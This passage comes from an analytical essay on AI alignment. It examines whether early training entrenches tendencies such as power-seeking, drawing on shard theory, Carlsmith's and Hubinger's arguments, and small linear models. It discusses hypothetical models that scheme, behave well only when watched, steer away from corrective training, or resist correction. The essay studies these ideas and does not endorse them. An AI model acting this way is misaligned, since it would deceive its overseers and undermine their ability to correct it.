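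The fifth step involves deliberate avoidance. Udell gives the example of someone who turns down a prestigious law school because it would feed an egotistical streak they dislike in themselves. Similarly, most people who know that heroin would feel very rewarding still avoid it, because they foresee what it would do to their other values.

Avoidance may not always take much foresight. peligrietzer, writing on an internet forum, argues that an agent can explore fairly freely without losing its existing values, because each reward changes it only a little. Someone who tries ketamine before studying mathematics may find the drug rewarding, but the new habit starts out weak. If its consequences conflict with something the person already values strongly, that value can stop the habit from growing.

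How far this applies to current AI systems depends on how much control they have over their training data. A language model has none in ordinary pretraining, because its predictions don't affect which text it sees next. In much of post-training, developers choose the questions and the model affects only its own answers. An agent working on long tasks has more control, because its early actions determine which situations it meets later.

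The experiments on primacy bias provide little support for the idea that an early habit lasts because it shapes the experience an agent later collects. When Nikishin and colleagues reused the stored experience of an agent that had failed, they found that the data were adequate and the problem was in the agent's weights. A direct test would train two agents to have the same early habit, let only one of them choose its later experience, and compare how long the habit lasts in each.

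Shard theory is also largely untested. Udell writes that it will probably fail as a full account of how agents acquire values. Turner says the details of his story are made up, and he thinks language modelling is more likely to lead to advanced AI than the reinforcement learning he describes. Hubinger says that letting a model influence its future training would basically not change his analysis. He counts as training everything that happens before the model can take a catastrophic action, and he assumes that deceptive and honest models behave identically during that period.

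Turner's story doesn't clearly favour broad or early tendencies either. The agent comes to value diamonds most because they are present whenever it receives a reward, so frequency matters as well as timing. Its drive for power also keeps growing, and its other values work against that drive. If an agent can protect its early values, it may also protect them from a drive for power.

### When enough training erases the path

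The path training takes may not matter if training favours one kind of final model. Carlsmith considers this possibility, then sets it aside for the rest of his analysis. A network has so many weights that gradient descent may nearly always find a route to the favoured kind, in which case enough training would lead there wherever the network started.

He suggests that training might first produce a model with long-term goals of gaining power, then gradually turn it into one that seeks only immediate reward, because seeking immediate reward takes less computation. Or it might produce the reward-seeker first and turn it into a schemer, because a schemer can have a simpler goal. Low path dependence would therefore undermine the third premise without making the outcome safe.

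As in the linear models, the path a model takes through training has most influence when the later data leave several solutions open. If two models behave identically on all the training data, the loss does not push gradient descent from one toward the other. Only weaker pressures remain, such as weight decay or a preference for simpler solutions, and these may need far more training to erase the path's influence than developers can afford.

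Carlsmith also questions whether training would produce lasting drives for power. Training counts reward over separate attempts, called *episodes*. Power may help within many episodes, but this gives a model no incentive to seek power after an episode ends. Developers can also include episodes that penalise power-seeking. A model that isn't yet trying to deceive them would still seek power in those episodes, and training would then change it.

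He sees several obstacles to relying on this. Developers may not think of every harmful goal that correlates with reward, so their corrective training may be too narrow. They may also not know when a model acquires *situational awareness*, an understanding that it is being trained and how training affects it. Pretraining already gives language models a lot of information about machine learning, which could leave little time for correction before that point. And a model might form a harmful long-term goal only afterwards, so early correction would have come too soon.

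### If the intended goal comes first

If early goals are hard to remove, developers could benefit by making sure that a good one comes first. Turner's plan depends on this, because his AI has to value diamonds early in training and keep valuing them until it can protect that value itself. He treats this as an engineering problem and lists open questions, including how to make the right value form and how to stop other values from displacing it.

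For language models, the intended goal may have a head start. Pretraining teaches a model what it means to follow directions and respect ethical limits, but predicting text does little to encourage long-term goals. Early in fine-tuning, gradient descent could therefore direct the model towards a goal it can already represent instead of building a rough substitute. If long-term planning developed only later, it would serve the intended goal, and entrenchment would help to protect that goal.

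Hubinger also expects a model to learn about the world before it has accurate goals, but he thinks it is difficult for gradient descent to give a model exactly the right goal. A model can understand what its developers want without caring about it. He compares such a model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling raised by a person follows the person, and learning more about mothers doesn't change this. The disagreement is about how easily training can turn an existing concept into a goal, which is a separate question from how long an early goal lasts.

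Good tendencies can be broad too. Ngo and colleagues mention that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French. Following instructions helps with almost every task in this kind of training, and probably with more tasks than gaining resources does. The four premises therefore imply that it should be among the hardest tendencies to remove.

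Experiments give developers little reason to count on early training to protect good tendencies. Sam and colleagues found that introducing safety data at the very start of pretraining did not make models safest under ordinary sampling, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Assuming that harmful early tendencies last but good ones are fragile would be inconsistent unless the two differ in some other way. They might differ because a tendency to seek power could give an agent a reason to resist correction, which a tendency to follow instructions usually would not.

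### What kind of entrenchment the argument requires

The evidence for the third premise looks quite different depending on which meaning of entrenchment it uses.

*Impaired later learning* would slow corrective training, but it would slow other learning too. Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test gave no sign that it favours what a network learned first. If impaired learning were the only problem, developers could try a higher learning rate or a partial reset.

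Later training can erase what a network learned first, which is called catastrophic forgetting, so *path dependence* doesn't make the earliest learning the most durable. But an early phase of training could make a drive for power more likely to appear later, as pretraining seems to have done for some of the cognitive biases that Itzhak and colleagues studied. Developers would then have no drive to remove at first, and would need to work out which later training brings it out.

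The argument requires *persistence*, the meaning with the least evidence that early timing matters. In Plantinga and colleagues' speech models, German survived only as a trace that sped up relearning, and the French training had never specifically penalised it. A comparable trace of power-seeking might not affect an agent's behaviour until further training revived it. That would matter to anyone who fine-tunes the agent later, but it is a much weaker claim than saying the drive stays active throughout.

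Zevin and Seidenberg's reading networks come closest to a controlled test of timing. In these networks, words learned early had a small advantage, which disappeared when later words shared letters and sounds with the early ones.

### Why breadth helps and hurts

Many tasks reinforce a broad tendency, but many can also correct it. A small linear model shows how these effects combine. Suppose a tendency's strength in each situation is the sum of a shared weight and a weight specific to that situation. At first the shared weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the tendency has full strength in every situation.

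Later training covers $K$ situations. In $m$ of them it pushes the tendency to 0, and in the other $K - m$ it keeps rewarding full strength. Gradient descent finds the solution closest to the starting weights, which leaves the tendency in a new, untrained situation with strength

$$\frac{K - m + 1}{K + 1}$$

For example:

| Situations that penalise it | Situations that reward it | Strength left in a new situation |
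|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 91% |
| 5 | 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 1 | 18% |

Correcting the tendency in a single situation halves it everywhere else if no other training supports it. If training in nine other situations still rewards it, the same correction barely changes the shared weight, and the network learns an exception. In this model, how far the tendency is removed depends on how much of the later training opposes it. The order in which the network first learned things has no effect if the starting weights are the same.

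This favours the fourth premise over the third. Many legitimate tasks require an agent to gain resources, such as money for a project or computing time. Developers who penalise resource-seeking only when it goes too far will keep rewarding it elsewhere, so the general tendency may survive with exceptions. It would survive because it remained useful, which is not persistence in the strict sense. It might survive equally well if it were learned late. Skills that depend on the tendency could protect it further, but only while training still uses them.

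A network can also learn the wrong exceptions to a broad tendency. If developers penalise power-seeking only when they notice it, a network that can tell when it is being watched may learn to restrain itself then and behave as before the rest of the time, as Ngo and colleagues fear. More corrective training of the same kind would strengthen this exception but do little to weaken the general tendency.

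An agent that chooses its own experience could make this worse by avoiding the situations that penalise it, which lowers $m$. Such avoidance is harder for a broad tendency that affects nearly everything the agent does than for a narrow habit that appears only in rare situations. The linear model doesn't cover an agent that understands its training and behaves well wherever it expects bad behaviour to be penalised. Training would then have no error to correct, however broad the underlying tendency and whenever the agent acquired it.
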